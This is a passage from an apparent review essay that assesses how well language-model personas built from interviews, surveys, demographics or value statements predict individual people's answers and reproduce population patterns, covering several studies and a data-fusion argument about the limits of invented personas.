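The best result, 75.2 percent, comes from Qwen fine-tuned with the interviews and survey answers. But this model was trained on other participants' answers to the same questions it was predicting, and no such answers exist for a new question. The decision trees had the same advantage. Using survey answers and demographics, they reached 72.6 percent after training on about 840 people's answers to each question, and 69.8 percent after training on 200. Without seeing anyone else's answers, Claude matched the 72.6 percent using interview and survey answers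 together, and nearly matched the 69.8 percent using the interview alone. So the language model's practical advantage is that it can predict answers to questions researchers haven't yet asked anyone.

### Where the "85 percent" came from

The first version of the paper became known for finding that interview personas replicated people's answers "85% as accurately" as the people replicated their own. Papers from November 2026 still repeat this figure, including *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) and *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026). Both correctly describe it as relative to people's own consistency, but it is out of date. It came from GPT-4o on all 177 questions, where the personas matched people's answers 68.85 percent of the time and people matched their own 81.25 percent of the time. Without the 27 overlapping questions, the GPT-4o figure is 83 percent.

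Dividing by retest agreement makes any method look good, because even a method with no personas scores well above zero. Giving everyone the most common answer is right 59.3 percent of the time, which is about 75 percent of the retest agreement of 79.5 percent. A reader told that a persona is "85 percent as accurate" as its person may not realize that the score without personas is already 75. The last column of the table instead shows how much of the gap between this modal baseline and retest agreement each method closes. Claude closes half of it when given the interview and a twentieth when given the demographic profile.

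Retest agreement isn't a true maximum either. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times out of ten. Two of their answers will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A persona that always gives the usual answer will be right 90 percent of the time, so its ratio will be about 110 percent. On the other hand, participants who remember and repeat their first answers raise retest agreement. Park and colleagues think this may have happened, because their participants were more consistent than other researchers' reliability estimates would suggest for most of the same questions.

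Averaging the ratio over individuals can distort it further. On the Big Five test, the trait profiles of personas built from both interviews and surveys correlated at 0.86 with those of the people they represented, while people's own two profiles correlated at 0.95. Yet the individual ratios averaged 1.00, which would mean that the personas matched people as well as people match themselves. This is probably because a few very inconsistent people produce very large ratios. In the rewritten paper, Park and colleagues moved the ratios to the supplement and put raw accuracy beside retest agreement in the main text.

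### What the model takes from a transcript

Interviews kept most of their advantage over demographic profiles when the researchers shortened the transcripts. Randomly deleting 80 percent of each transcript's questions and answers, the equivalent of 96 minutes of talk, lowered accuracy only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent and preserved about three quarters of the lead. Replacing each full transcript instead with a bullet-point summary written by GPT-4o gave an accuracy of 68.7 percent and preserved about nine tenths of the lead.

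So most of the benefit comes from facts about the person, and little from how they talk or from having an unbroken story. This counts somewhat against the idea that a life narrative works because it is structured like a self. It suggests that a list of the right facts about a real person would do nearly as well as their autobiography, though it doesn't refute the Berkeley group, who use base models and mostly measure populations.

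Park and colleagues identify two processes behind the interview's advantage, retrieval and inference. In retrieval, the model finds an answer the person gave while talking about something else. For example, someone who says they are too ill to work when asked about their health has also answered a question about employment. In inference, the model combines what the person said with general knowledge. A participant who distrusts banks and prefers credit unions probably has little confidence in banks as institutions, and one who has been on disability benefits for 17 years probably has no supervisor at work.

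To see how much these processes could explain, the team had Claude label the transcripts of 200 participants. Participants had stated the answers to 10.5 percent of the scored questions in their interviews, and had stated or implied the answers to 41.4 percent. On the remaining questions, the interview personas were still about five points more accurate than the profile personas. Park and colleagues say they don't fully understand why. The model may be using cues too weak for a labeler to count as implying an answer.

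Some of these inferences are less personal than they seem. One participant said they were "very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations," and Claude used this to infer their view of the death penalty. That inference relies on a belief about liberals, and it would be wrong for a liberal who supports executions. In such cases the interview provides a better label for the person than the profile did, but Claude still infers their views from what it knows about the group.

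The accuracy figures also look different when the questions are about values:

| Type of question (number) | Profile | Interview | Survey answers | Both | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and votes (67) | 62% | 67% | 69% | 71% | 78% |
| Social and moral attitudes (30) | 61% | 65% | 68% | 69% | 79% |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and class (18) | 45% | 66% | 62% | 68% | 76% |
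| Facts and behaviors (35) | 65% | 80% | 76% | 81% | 85% |

The two-hour interview improved on the profile by 15 points for facts and behaviors, but by only four for social and moral attitudes. Much of this difference arose because the transcripts stated or implied the answers to 70 percent of the factual questions but only 24 percent of the social and moral ones. Even with survey answers added, the personas closed less than half of the gap between profile and retest on social and moral questions, compared with four fifths on factual ones.

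Survey answers predicted attitudes better than interviews did, partly because they included answers to closely related questions. For example, a model predicting someone's view of premarital sex could use their view of sex between young teenagers. In an earlier run with GPT-4o on 100 participants, survey personas were right 64 percent of the time when the researchers removed only the question being predicted, and 60 percent when they removed its whole block of related questions. Interview personas were right 64 percent of the time, so they did better than survey personas in the stricter test. The choice between a survey and an interview may therefore depend on how similar the new questions are to the ones already asked.

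The survey answers in the prompt came from the same sitting as the answers to be predicted. When the researchers instead scored the personas against answers given two weeks later, the interview personas scored 68.5 percent and the survey personas 67.7 percent. Some of the survey's predictive power may therefore come from people's passing moods or the way they filled in forms that day, though the difference is small.

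Newer models are more accurate, but not because they make better use of what people say. Claude Opus 5.5 was about four points more accurate than GPT-4o on average across the five inputs, but the advantage of the combined input over the demographic profile barely changed, from 12.1 points to 12.4. This again suggests that accuracy is limited mainly by what the researchers know about each person.

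### Eight distortions

Personas can each match their person on most questions and still, as a group, not resemble a population. Park and colleagues therefore measured eight distortions reported in earlier studies, comparing personas built from profiles with personas built from both interviews and surveys.

| Distortion | What the number measures | Profile | Combined | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
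| Mean bias | Shift in a question's average answer, relative to people's spread | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Variance compression | Spread of answers relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distributional distance | Wasserstein distance, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Over-constraint | Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Dimensionality collapse | Share of variation that lies along a single dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
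| Ideological sorting | Average strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Effect-size inflation | Size of experimental effects relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality | Excess of money-maximizing choices in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The last column gives the share of the profile personas' error that the combined input removed. For variance compression, the spread rose from 0.70 to 0.87 of the human spread, an increase of 57 percent of the distance from 0.70 to 1. The median across the eight measures is 53.5 percent for the combined input, 42 percent for the interview alone, and 40 percent for survey answers alone.

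The first six improvements are real, since each estimate is precise to within about five points. But none of the distortions disappeared, and the median doesn't reflect the complete failure in the last row, since it would be the same if hyper-rationality had become ten times worse. The amount of distortion also depends on the model. With GPT-4o, the profile personas' answers had 0.94 times the spread of human answers, so there was little variance compression to fix.

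The main benefit of people's own accounts is in predicting individuals, as the information argument implies. For matching a population, an existing poll is better than any of these personas. On 132 questions shared with the public 2022 General Social Survey, the survey's published answers had an average total variation distance of 0.071 from the participants' answers, compared with 0.106 for the combined personas. But predicting that each participant would give the survey's most common answer was right only 56.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the combined personas.

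Park and colleagues also reran tests from a large digital-twin study and found that the combined personas' answers matched those of the person each was based on more often than they matched the model's default answers.

The first version of the paper claimed that interviews make accuracy more equal across groups. The newer results only partly support this. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 points with a profile and 5.2 with the combined input. With the interview alone it was 6.9, which is not a statistically significant improvement, and the gap between racial groups grew from 1.8 to 3.6 points.

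### Games and experiments

The personas were much worse at predicting what people did in economic games. The dictator game, with $5 to divide, and the trust game, with up to $3 to send, had the same rules as in the Berkeley group's study. In the public goods game, four players each chose how much of $4 to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and split equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each chose whether to cooperate or to gain at the other's expense.

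Choices were measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, compared with 0.27 for profile personas, 0.28 for interview personas and 0.29 for combined personas. These differences were not statistically significant. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. So using two hours of interview and a long survey to predict how much someone would give or contribute was no more accurate than using the average.

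The personas only weakly predicted which people were more generous than others. Within each game, the interview personas' choices correlated with people's at 0.11 on average, compared with 0.04 for profile personas and 0.44 for people's own retest. The 0.66 that Kinzinger and Hartmann report for the games comes from the first version of the paper, which correlated each person's five choices with the persona's five. That measure mainly reflects whether personas chose larger amounts in the games where people generally do.

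"Hyper-rationality" is a slightly misleading name for what went wrong. In the trust game, the second players returned 47 percent of the tripled money, or about $1.41 for each dollar sent, so sending everything earned the most. People sent 68 percent on average and the combined personas sent 52, so the personas trusted less and also earned less. When Claude had no information about a person, it sent half in the trust game and contributed half in the public goods game, and the personas stayed close to those defaults. Personal information helped substantially only in the prisoner's dilemma, where 64 percent of people cooperated, compared with 98 percent of profile personas and 70 percent of combined ones.

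In the experiments, by contrast, the personas reacted too strongly. In one, participants recalled either stepping into a conflict between friends or staying out of one, then rated how beneficial stepping in was. Those who recalled stepping in rated it 0.90 standard deviations higher. Among personas given the combined input, the difference was 5.18 standard deviations. Across the five experiments, the median effect was 4.9 times the human size with the combined input and 8.2 times with a profile. Just over a third of the excess with the combined input comes from the personas' smaller spread of answers, and the rest comes from larger differences between the conditions.

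The combined personas got the direction of the effect right in four of the five experiments, and in the fifth the human effect was close to zero. They could therefore help researchers choose which experiments to run, but not how many people to recruit. In another experiment, people imagined being a typist and deciding whether to offer a client a free sample. Detecting the human effect reliably takes about 145 people per condition, but a researcher relying on the combined personas would recruit eight. The first version of the paper reported a correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human effect sizes, but this was partly due to a calculation error, and the corrected figure for the same GPT-4o personas is 0.68. Newer models are not necessarily better, since interview personas inflated effects by a median factor of 3.3 with GPT-4o and 5.2 with Claude.

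These failures limit what we can conclude when a persona states someone's values. A person can sincerely tell an interviewer that they care about fairness without revealing how they would divide $5 with a stranger. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people understand themselves and the values they express, but not how those values turn into behavior when money or reputation is at stake. The transcripts fit this explanation, since no participant said how they would play, and Claude found grounds for an inference in only 5.5 percent of cases. Fine-tuning the model on other participants' game choices reduced the average error to 0.24, but it did so by making the model give nearly everyone the same answer.

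Claude's strong default choices could also be part of the problem, and this study can't fully separate their effect from that of missing information. Five short games played for a few dollars are a narrow sample of behavior. The personas did well on survey questions about behavior, such as whether someone had voted, but those answers are self-reports too.

### Limits of the study

Park and colleagues tested their main simulations on one closed model, whose behavior may change between versions. All the interviews and surveys were in English. They chose experiments whose effects should be detectable with about 1,000 people, so the results may not carry over to subtler effects. They warn that simulating individuals accurately doesn't guarantee that the simulated population will match the real one, and that anyone who needs exact effect sizes, subgroup differences or population distributions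 needs to check those separately. They don't claim that simulated answers can or should replace human ones.

The sample came from an online panel and included too few people without a high school diploma (2.3 percent, against a target of 10.6). Predictions were about four points less accurate for people who didn't return for the second round, so the main accuracy figures are probably a little high for the public as a whole. The advantage of the combined input over the profile was almost the same for those who didn't return, at 11.8 points.

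The method is also expensive upfront. Participants received $60 for the interview and first round of tests, while simulating one person's 244 answers from the transcript cost about $0.72 at list prices. Park and colleagues recommend the method when researchers will reuse the same interviews for many questions, and only when the interviews are relevant to those questions. For example, an interview about fashion would be a poor basis for predicting someone's views on exercise.

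Three of the researchers cofounded Simile, a company that sells personas, and another holds equity in it. The team collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company was founded, but made the revisions afterward. The code and aggregate results are public, and academics can apply for access to the participants' survey answers. The team has not publicly released the interviews, which are hard to anonymize.

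## The case that personas repeat beliefs about groups

Skeptics argue that a model given a demographic profile answers from what people commonly say about that kind of person, and partly from the layout of the question. They say this is why a profile improves a persona's answers only a little, while an interview improves them a lot. On this view, a persona of a 47-year-old Polish woman gives the answer that writers associate with Polish women of that age, regardless of what any particular woman thinks.

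If personas repeat beliefs about groups, changing the group label should change the answers, while adding detail about the individual should have little effect. Personas should also match group averages better than they match individual people. Presenting the answer scale differently might change the answers too, even though the person described stays the same.

### Outsiders' portrayals and flattened groups

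A prompt that names a group may lead a model to imitate people who write about that group instead of its members. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) call this misportrayal in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They point out that online text rarely states its author's race, age or disability, and that when a text does mention "a blind person," the writer is often somebody else. Misportrayal is a problem for the Berkeley group's idea that a prompt works by selecting a kind of author, because an explicit label might select the wrong kind.

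To test whether language models misportray groups, researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities, such as Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered open-ended questions as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four chat models from 2023, including GPT-4, then answered the same questions as a member of each group. After removing words that named the group, the researchers measured whether each model's answers were more similar to the members' answers or to the imitations.

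How often the models misportrayed a group depended on the group and the question. Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each identity and question. Asked what it is like to be such a person in America, models were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons when playing a White person, 18 when playing a person with impaired vision, and 16 when playing a non-binary person. On political questions, they resembled outsiders in more than half of the comparisons for people with impaired vision, non-binary people, women and Generation Z, but in under a third for White people. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

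One model playing a person with impaired vision began its answer about immigration with a caveat that it might not be able to see the border. Outsiders can also get a group's values wrong. Wang and colleagues cite autism, where caretakers and relatives may advocate medical treatment while autistic people prefer accommodations and less stigma.

They also found flattening, meaning that the models' answers varied too little within a group. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five possible positions. When playing non-binary people, models often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored, whereas one real participant described using both "he" and "they." Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its text incoherent, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

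Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training, which rewards a model for producing likely text. This explanation is doubtful as it stands, because a perfectly trained model sampled at a temperature of 1, as in their study, would give rare answers as often as people write them. All four models were instruction-tuned, so the tuning could be the cause, as the Berkeley group would expect.

The study also gives some support for less direct prompts. When the researchers replaced the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers often moved closer to those of Black participants but didn't fully match them. What people write about themselves appears next to their names, but often without such labels. A life story might help for the same reason, but the study didn't test one.

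### One stated fact brings others with it

A model also fills in details the prompt leaves out, and those details can change when a stated fact changes. Gui and Toubia (2023) showed this in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* with 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the usual price. When the prompt gave a higher price, GPT-4o mini also filled in higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for the competing product.

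Those assumptions are sensible in an ordinary shop, where prices tend to move together, but wrong in an experiment that changes one price and holds everything else constant. As the price rose, purchases among 991 human participants fell, while the model's simulated purchases rose at first and then fell.

The same thing could happen with a persona. Suppose a researcher changes "Republican" to "Democrat" to see how party affects an answer. The model may also answer as if the person were now less religious and more likely to live in a city. In causal notation, the researcher wants P(answer | do(party)), how the same person would answer if only their party changed, but the model estimates P(answer | party), how people of that party answer. The extra assumptions are useful for estimating what Democrats think, as long as they are accurate, but they are wrong for a churchgoing Democrat in a small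 town.

Stating more facts in the prompt can help, but it can also create a new problem. Adding demographics made the simulated purchases more realistic but did not fully fix them. When Gui and Toubia also stated the competing price in a test with Coca-Cola, the personas bought Coke only if it cost no more than the competitor. In another test, as they raised the number of stated traits from 14 to 30, the error first fell and then rose. They suggest that a model gives too much weight to whatever the prompt mentions.

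Telling the models that the researchers had set the price at random reduced the error for every model tested, by between 1 percent and more than 60 percent. But the new prompt also told the model to act as an expert predicting customers' behavior instead of as a customer, so either change could have helped. All this evidence concerns groceries, so it supports the skeptics' view of values only by analogy.

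### Thirty countries and one label

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026, not the Wang of the flattening study) ran a much larger test with the European Social Survey, which asks the same questions in many countries. It used 685 respondents from each of 30 countries and 42 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration, religion and happiness. Two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), answered as each respondent. The models received only a one-paragraph demographic profile of 20 facts, which Wang calls a backstory.

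For each question, Wang averaged the answers within each country and calculated the correlation between the 30 human averages and the 30 simulated ones, which shows how well the model ranks the countries. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.98. Qwen, the better model, did much worse:

| What the prediction uses | Median correlation across countries |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and birth year | −0.03 |
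| Age, sex, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Full profile without country or region | 0.34 |
| Full profile | 0.44 |
| Average of neighboring countries, with no model | 0.55 |

The model ranked countries no better with richer profiles than with the country name alone. This is more telling than its failure to rank them when it knew only people's age and sex, which is unsurprising. Adding political identity or socioeconomic facts to the short profile made the ranking worse. Adding household income didn't improve the ranking on questions about income.

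Wang then gave every respondent the wrong country and left the other facts alone. If the model only repeated a belief about the named country, Finns labeled as Portuguese should answer like the Portuguese. On the 29 questions whose scales run in the usual direction, the correlation with respondents' real countries fell to 0.34, compared with 0.40 when the profile named no country, so the false label affected the answers. But the answers matched the falsely named countries barely better than the real ones, and far less well than the 0.56 that correct labels produced.

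The swap only partly fits the skeptics' account. A false country label changes the answers but does not fully determine them, so other facts in the profile must matter too. Some of those facts, such as education categories that differ between countries, hint at the real country. A simple classifier could identify the country from the other facts 29 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent by guessing.

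Wang describes the country label as a "country-level assumption" but acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish a stereotype from accurate information about national opinion. Wang favors the first explanation because accurate information would reproduce the size of the differences between countries as well as their order. The simulated averages had only 28 percent of the human spread, and they were too high in every country. This is suggestive, but a model could contain accurate information and still compress the differences when answering, since tuned models compress answers in many other settings.

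### Scales that run backwards

On 11 of the 42 questions, the model ranked the countries backwards. Its correlations ranged from −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, to 0.82, on trust in the police. The −0.82 doesn't necessarily mean that the model has absurd beliefs about which countries are tolerant.

The main cause was the answer scale. On the question about gay men and lesbians, 1 means "agree strongly" and 5 means "disagree strongly." Human respondents see a card with these labels, but the model's prompt included only "Scale: 1-5." If the model treated higher numbers as more agreement, it would answer 5 for someone in a tolerant country, which the survey would count as strong disagreement. Ten of the 11 backward rankings were on questions with reversed scales like this one.

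Wang tested this explanation by naming the two ends of the scale in words for 22 of the questions. With numbers alone, giving the model the country improved its rankings on ordinary questions and worsened them on reversed ones. With the ends named, giving the country improved the rankings on all ten ordinary questions and eight of the ten reversed questions in the main analysis. Llama showed the same pattern. For Qwen, the median correlation on the 22 questions was 0.65 with the ends named and 0.32 in a run with numbers alone.

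This supports the skeptics' claim that the form of a question can drive the answers. It also weakens some of their other evidence, because most of Wang's experiments used the format that the model misread. Wang suggests that the model has learned more about what people publicly say about a country, such as how much its people trust its institutions, than about what residents report about their own health, income or safety. But the health, income and safety questions whose results came out backwards also had reversed scales, so the format may explain that pattern too.

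A summary statistic could easily have hidden the backward rankings. The correlation between people's and personas' averages is 0.82 across all questions and countries together. Most of that comes from differences between questions, because both people and personas usually have higher averages on a 0-to-10 scale than on a 1-to-4 scale.

### Averages without individuals

The personas reproduced almost none of the differences between people in the same country. Across the two models and two styles of prompt, the median correlation between personas and their own respondents was never above 0.028. A linear regression using only age, sex, education, income and left-right position reached a much higher 0.210, though it had an advantage because Wang fitted it to these respondents' own answers. When Wang ran the simulation again, 95 percent of the variation among personas from the same country came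 from random differences between runs.

Naming the ends of the scale helped here too, raising the median from 0.010 to 0.079 on the 22 questions. The misread scales therefore explain some, but not most, of the failure. Asking Qwen to predict the person's answer, rather than to answer as the person, made no detectable difference.

Accurate simulated averages for a country didn't predict accurate individual answers. Across 42 averages, the correlation between real and simulated values was 0.91 for Switzerland and 0.75 for Israel, yet individual answers were more accurate in Israel (0.077) than in Switzerland (0.014). A researcher who checks only the averages could choose the wrong country for a study of individuals.

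Even for the averages, the full-profile personas did worse than a method that needs no language model, which is to predict a country's average from its neighbors. That method had a typical error of 5.6 percent of the scale, compared with 18 percent for the personas, and it was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. The misread scales can't explain this, because most of those questions had ordinary scales. But the neighbor method works only when someone has already asked the same question in neighboring countries, and the main attraction of personas is that they can answer new questions.

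Demographic detail added little in a separate test within the United States. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) put 31 World Values Survey questions to Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, both with and without up to eight facts about each respondent, including religion, occupation and ethnicity. Adding the facts changed Llama's individual accuracy from 37.0 to 36.6 percent and Qwen's from 39.1 to 39.8 percent. Random guessing scored 27.3 percent.

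Neither change was statistically significant. The paper's abstract says personas significantly reduce performance "in many cases," a stronger claim than these results support. The facts made little difference on most questions, and the largest shifts tended to be in small groups, such as the four farm owners, where chance matters most. Taday Morocho and colleagues didn't report a modal baseline, so it is unclear whether the models beat it.

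### Results that depend on the researcher's choices

If the layout of a scale can reverse a result, researchers who make different reasonable choices could reach different conclusions. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, tried 252 ways of simulating the same 85 people. These varied the model (nine in all), its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information (three levels), and whether the model saw the questions one at a time, one scale at a time or all at once.

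The people had completed one scale measuring the belief that the world is just and another comparing their gut feelings toward Black and White Americans. Their scores on the two correlated at 0.26. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One version with GPT-3.5 came close, at 0.24, but raising only its temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18.

Some of this apparent error comes from the small human sample. The 95 percent interval for the human correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.45, and when Cummins split the 85 people into random halves, one half predicted the other about as badly as a typical simulation did. But the most extreme simulated correlations are well outside that interval. Randomness in the models' output doesn't explain the range, which was just as wide among versions with a temperature of zero.

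No version was best at everything, either. More demographic information generally helped a model rank people from low to high, though the correlations never exceeded 0.40. But versions that ranked people better on the just-world scale tended to be worse at recovering the relationship between the two scales. Cummins then repeated the part of Argyle and colleagues' founding silicon-sampling study that compared relationships among survey answers in people and personas. Across 66 alternative versions, the correlation between the simulated and human patterns of relationships ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

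Enthusiasts and skeptics can both report whichever version supports their view, since one scores 0.84 and another 0.23. Wang's study is less open to this criticism than most, because Wang reports many versions and classified the scales before looking at the results. Even so, a reader who saw only the numbers-only version would think the model knew much less about countries.

### Larger models and richer inputs

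Defenders of personas can reply that these tests used small models and demographic profiles rather than life stories. The objection about size is fair but probably not decisive, since even the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 gained little from a demographic profile in the interview study.

Suchecki and Florès tested larger models and richer inputs on the same round of the European Social Survey. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each respondent's country, nine other background facts and 21 answers about personal values, such as how much the person cares about nature or tradition. The correlation between the personas' answers and those of the real individuals was below 0.3 for both models, but far higher than in Wang's study. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, though, because Suchecki and Florès pooled people from 28 countries, so personas could raise the correlation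 by reflecting differences between countries.

The models still made poor use of the facts they were given. Predictions from a regression using the same 31 facts, trained on other respondents' answers, would correlate at about 0.44 with people's actual answers. The models tied opinions too closely to those facts, which explained 19 percent of the variation in people's answers but about 70 percent in the answers of Gemini's personas and about 73 percent in those of GPT-5-mini's.

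They also relied heavily on whichever fact sounded most like the question. When GPT-5-mini answered whether it felt personally responsible for reducing climate change, the person's stated concern for nature accounted for 62 percent of the variation that the profile explained. Among people, it accounted for 25 percent, and country mattered more. This resembles Gui and Toubia's finding that a model gives too much weight to what the prompt mentions. The order of the prompt may also have contributed, because the values always came just before the question and Suchecki and Florès didn't test other orders.

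These results change the skeptics' claim more than they refute it. With values in the prompt, country accounted for 9 percent of the explained variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 32 percent in people's. So national stereotypes weren't the main problem. The model seems to have applied a simple rule about what people who care about nature think, and a person can be an exception to that rule just as they can to a national stereotype.

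Some errors weren't tied to any group. About 80 percent of Gemini's personas and 89 percent of GPT-5-mini's said they were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33 percent of people. Almost no personas said they were not interested at all, although one in five people did. Both models' personas were also more worried about climate change and less religious than the real people. These errors look like default tendencies of the models, which a profile only partly overrides.

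The reply about life stories is harder to assess because none of these tests used them. The best evidence for it is the Berkeley group's work on partisan misperceptions, in which longer stories often brought personas' answers closer to those party members actually give. This is some evidence against misportrayal, but it doesn't show that an invented story can recover a real person's views.

### Personas built from measured values

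Another reply is that researchers have described people by the wrong facts. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) built personas from what people said they valued. They started with ten items from the World Values Survey that political scientists use to place societies on two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from emphasizing survival to emphasizing self-expression.

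The researchers used a language model to turn each possible survey answer into a sentence beginning with "You." To simulate Moldova, they sampled real Moldovan respondents, combined the sentences that matched each one's answers into a persona, and asked a model 35 other questions from the survey. They averaged the results across personas and repeated this for ten countries and 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and several open models.

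For most combinations of model and country, these personas predicted the national averages better than prompts that named the country or listed demographic facts. The improvement was largest for countries that models usually portray poorly, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to the value sentences made only a modest difference. These results are good evidence that a model can do more than repeat what it associates with a country name.

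The wording of the sentences also affected accuracy, so Gui and Toubia's problem arises in attitude surveys too. Abels and colleagues asked for sentences that would discourage unwarranted inferences, so that opposing homosexuality, for example, wouldn't imply conservative views on everything else. Sentences without this precaution gave less accurate results. Models evidently infer many other opinions from a single one, and careful wording can reduce the resulting errors.

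The method needs a values survey from the country it simulates, which limits its practical use. Some of the 35 questions it tries to predict are also close to its inputs. The ten input items partly measure religious values, and the 35 questions include how important religion is to the person and how often they attend services. The researchers compared their personas with other prompts but not with a regression or an average of neighboring countries, so it isn't clear that a language model was needed.

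The answers were also still too uniform, so Abels and colleagues added a correction. Suppose a persona gives the three answers on a scale from 1 to 3 probabilities of 4, 32 and 64 percent, for an average of 2.6. Raising the temperature to 2 changes these to 13, 36 and 51 percent, which adds variety but lowers the average to 2.38. The correction therefore also tilts the probabilities back toward one end of the scale:

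new probability of answer r ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × e^(βr)

Here T is the temperature, and the researchers choose β to keep the average unchanged. In the example, this gives 6, 28 and 66 percent, a slightly more varied distribution that still averages 2.6. The researchers set T for each question using people's answers to the other questions, and the corrected distributions came much closer to human ones.

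But the added variety comes from a formula, not from more information about any person. The formula can make the right share of simulated Moldovans disagree with the majority without identifying which real Moldovans do. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that better predictions for a population don't imply accurate predictions for individuals, and they didn't test individual accuracy.

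## Whether an invented person can match a particular real one

Suppose a researcher wants to know what a particular woman thinks about immigration, but instead asks a stranger of the same age, sex, education, income and politics. The stranger is a real person with real values, yet her answer is weak evidence of what the first woman thinks.

An invented persona can match a real person no better than a stranger with the same demographics can. Anthology pairs each story with a survey respondent by demographics, so the rest of the narrator's life is unrelated to the respondent's. This design causes some failure to match individuals, however good the model is, and the size of that failure can be calculated with simple algebra.

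### The limit

The calculation below is original arithmetic, not a published finding. It treats a person's answer as a number on a scale and splits it into two parts:

V = m(D) + U

Here D is the person's demographics and m(D) is the average answer among people who share them. U is the difference between the person's answer and that average, and it reflects everything else about the person. R² is the share of the variation in people's answers that m(D) accounts for.

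An ideal invented persona answers V′ = m(D) + U′. This assumes that the model knows the correct average for every kind of person, and that U′ varies as much as U does among people. It also assumes that U′ is independent of U, because the model knows nothing about the respondent except D. Across many pairs of respondent and persona, the two answers then have only m(D) in common, so

correlation(V, V′) = Var(m(D)) / Var(V) = R²

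A researcher could instead skip the persona and predict m(D) for each respondent. These predictions have the same covariance with people's answers, but their standard deviation is only R times as large as people's, so

correlation(V, m(D)) = R² / R = R

In Wang's European data, a regression on five demographic facts gave an R of 0.21. An ideal persona invented from those facts would correlate with its respondent at 0.044, while the best demographic prediction would reach 0.21. The persona's limit is much higher when demographics predict the answer better. If party and ideology predicted votes with an R of 0.7, an ideal persona would reach 0.49.

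Statisticians met the same problem in data fusion, which combines surveys of different people. They pair each respondent in one survey with a "statistical twin" in another and copy over the twin's answers. Rässler (2004), in *Data Fusion*, gives the covariance between a respondent's own answer X and a copied answer Y as cov(E(X|Z), E(Y|Z)), where Z is the set of facts used for matching. If X and Y are answers to the same question, this is the variance of m(D). Kiesl and Rässler (2006), in *How Valid Can Data Fusion Be?*, conclude that reproducing every individual's true answer is "totally out of reach."

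Rässler's formula also gives a reason not to use invented personas to fill gaps in real people's questionnaires. Suppose two opinions correlate at 0.5 among people, and demographics predict each with an R of 0.21. A researcher who takes one opinion from real respondents and the other from their matched personas will find a correlation of at most 0.044, even if the personas are perfect and their own two answers correlate at 0.5.

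The limit comes from matching on demographics, not from the story being fiction. A pool of 35,000 stories may well contain a narrator who would agree with a given respondent about nearly everything, but a researcher can't tell from demographics which narrator that is. The researcher could try to find that narrator by comparing the personas' answers with some of the respondent's. This could overcome the limit, but the information about the respondent would then come from a self-report.

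### Multiple-choice answers

The same thing happens when researchers count exact matches. Suppose 60 percent of a demographic group choose answer A, 30 percent choose B and 10 percent choose C. A persona that answers like a randomly chosen member of the group will match a given member 46 percent of the time on average (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). A persona that always answers A will match 60 percent of the time, but it makes the group look unanimous.

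Rässler reports a similar example from the statistician Donald Rubin. Someone tosses a coin 10,000 times, with a 60 percent chance of heads, and loses 9,000 of the results. Filling every gap with "heads" is right 60 percent of the time, but it makes 96 percent of all the tosses heads. Filling the gaps at random, with a 60 percent chance of heads, is right only 52 percent of the time but keeps the share of heads at about 60 percent.

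When most people give the same answer to a question, a high score can be little evidence that each persona resembles the person it is paired with. If 90 percent of people say yes, personas that say yes at random 90 percent of the time will match 82 percent of people on average. If exactly 90 percent of the personas say yes, even the worst possible pairing of personas with people matches 80 percent.

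Predicting individuals as well as possible also distorts the simulated population. In *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, van Buuren (2026) simulated data in which two predictors explained about a fifth of the variation in an outcome, then deleted half of the outcomes. Random draws from the right distribution had twice the squared error of the best predictions. But filling the gaps with the best predictions shrank the outcome's standard deviation from 1.04 to 0.82 and raised its correlation with one predictor from 0.48 to 0.60, while the random draws reproduced both figures correctly.

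Researchers usually treat those two errors, variance compression and a form of over-constraint, as faults of language models. But any method that makes the best single guess about each person will produce them unless its information nearly determines the person's answers, though they can also have other causes in language models. With demographics alone, researchers have to choose between the best guess for each person and a realistic population.

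### What individual scores and population scores can show

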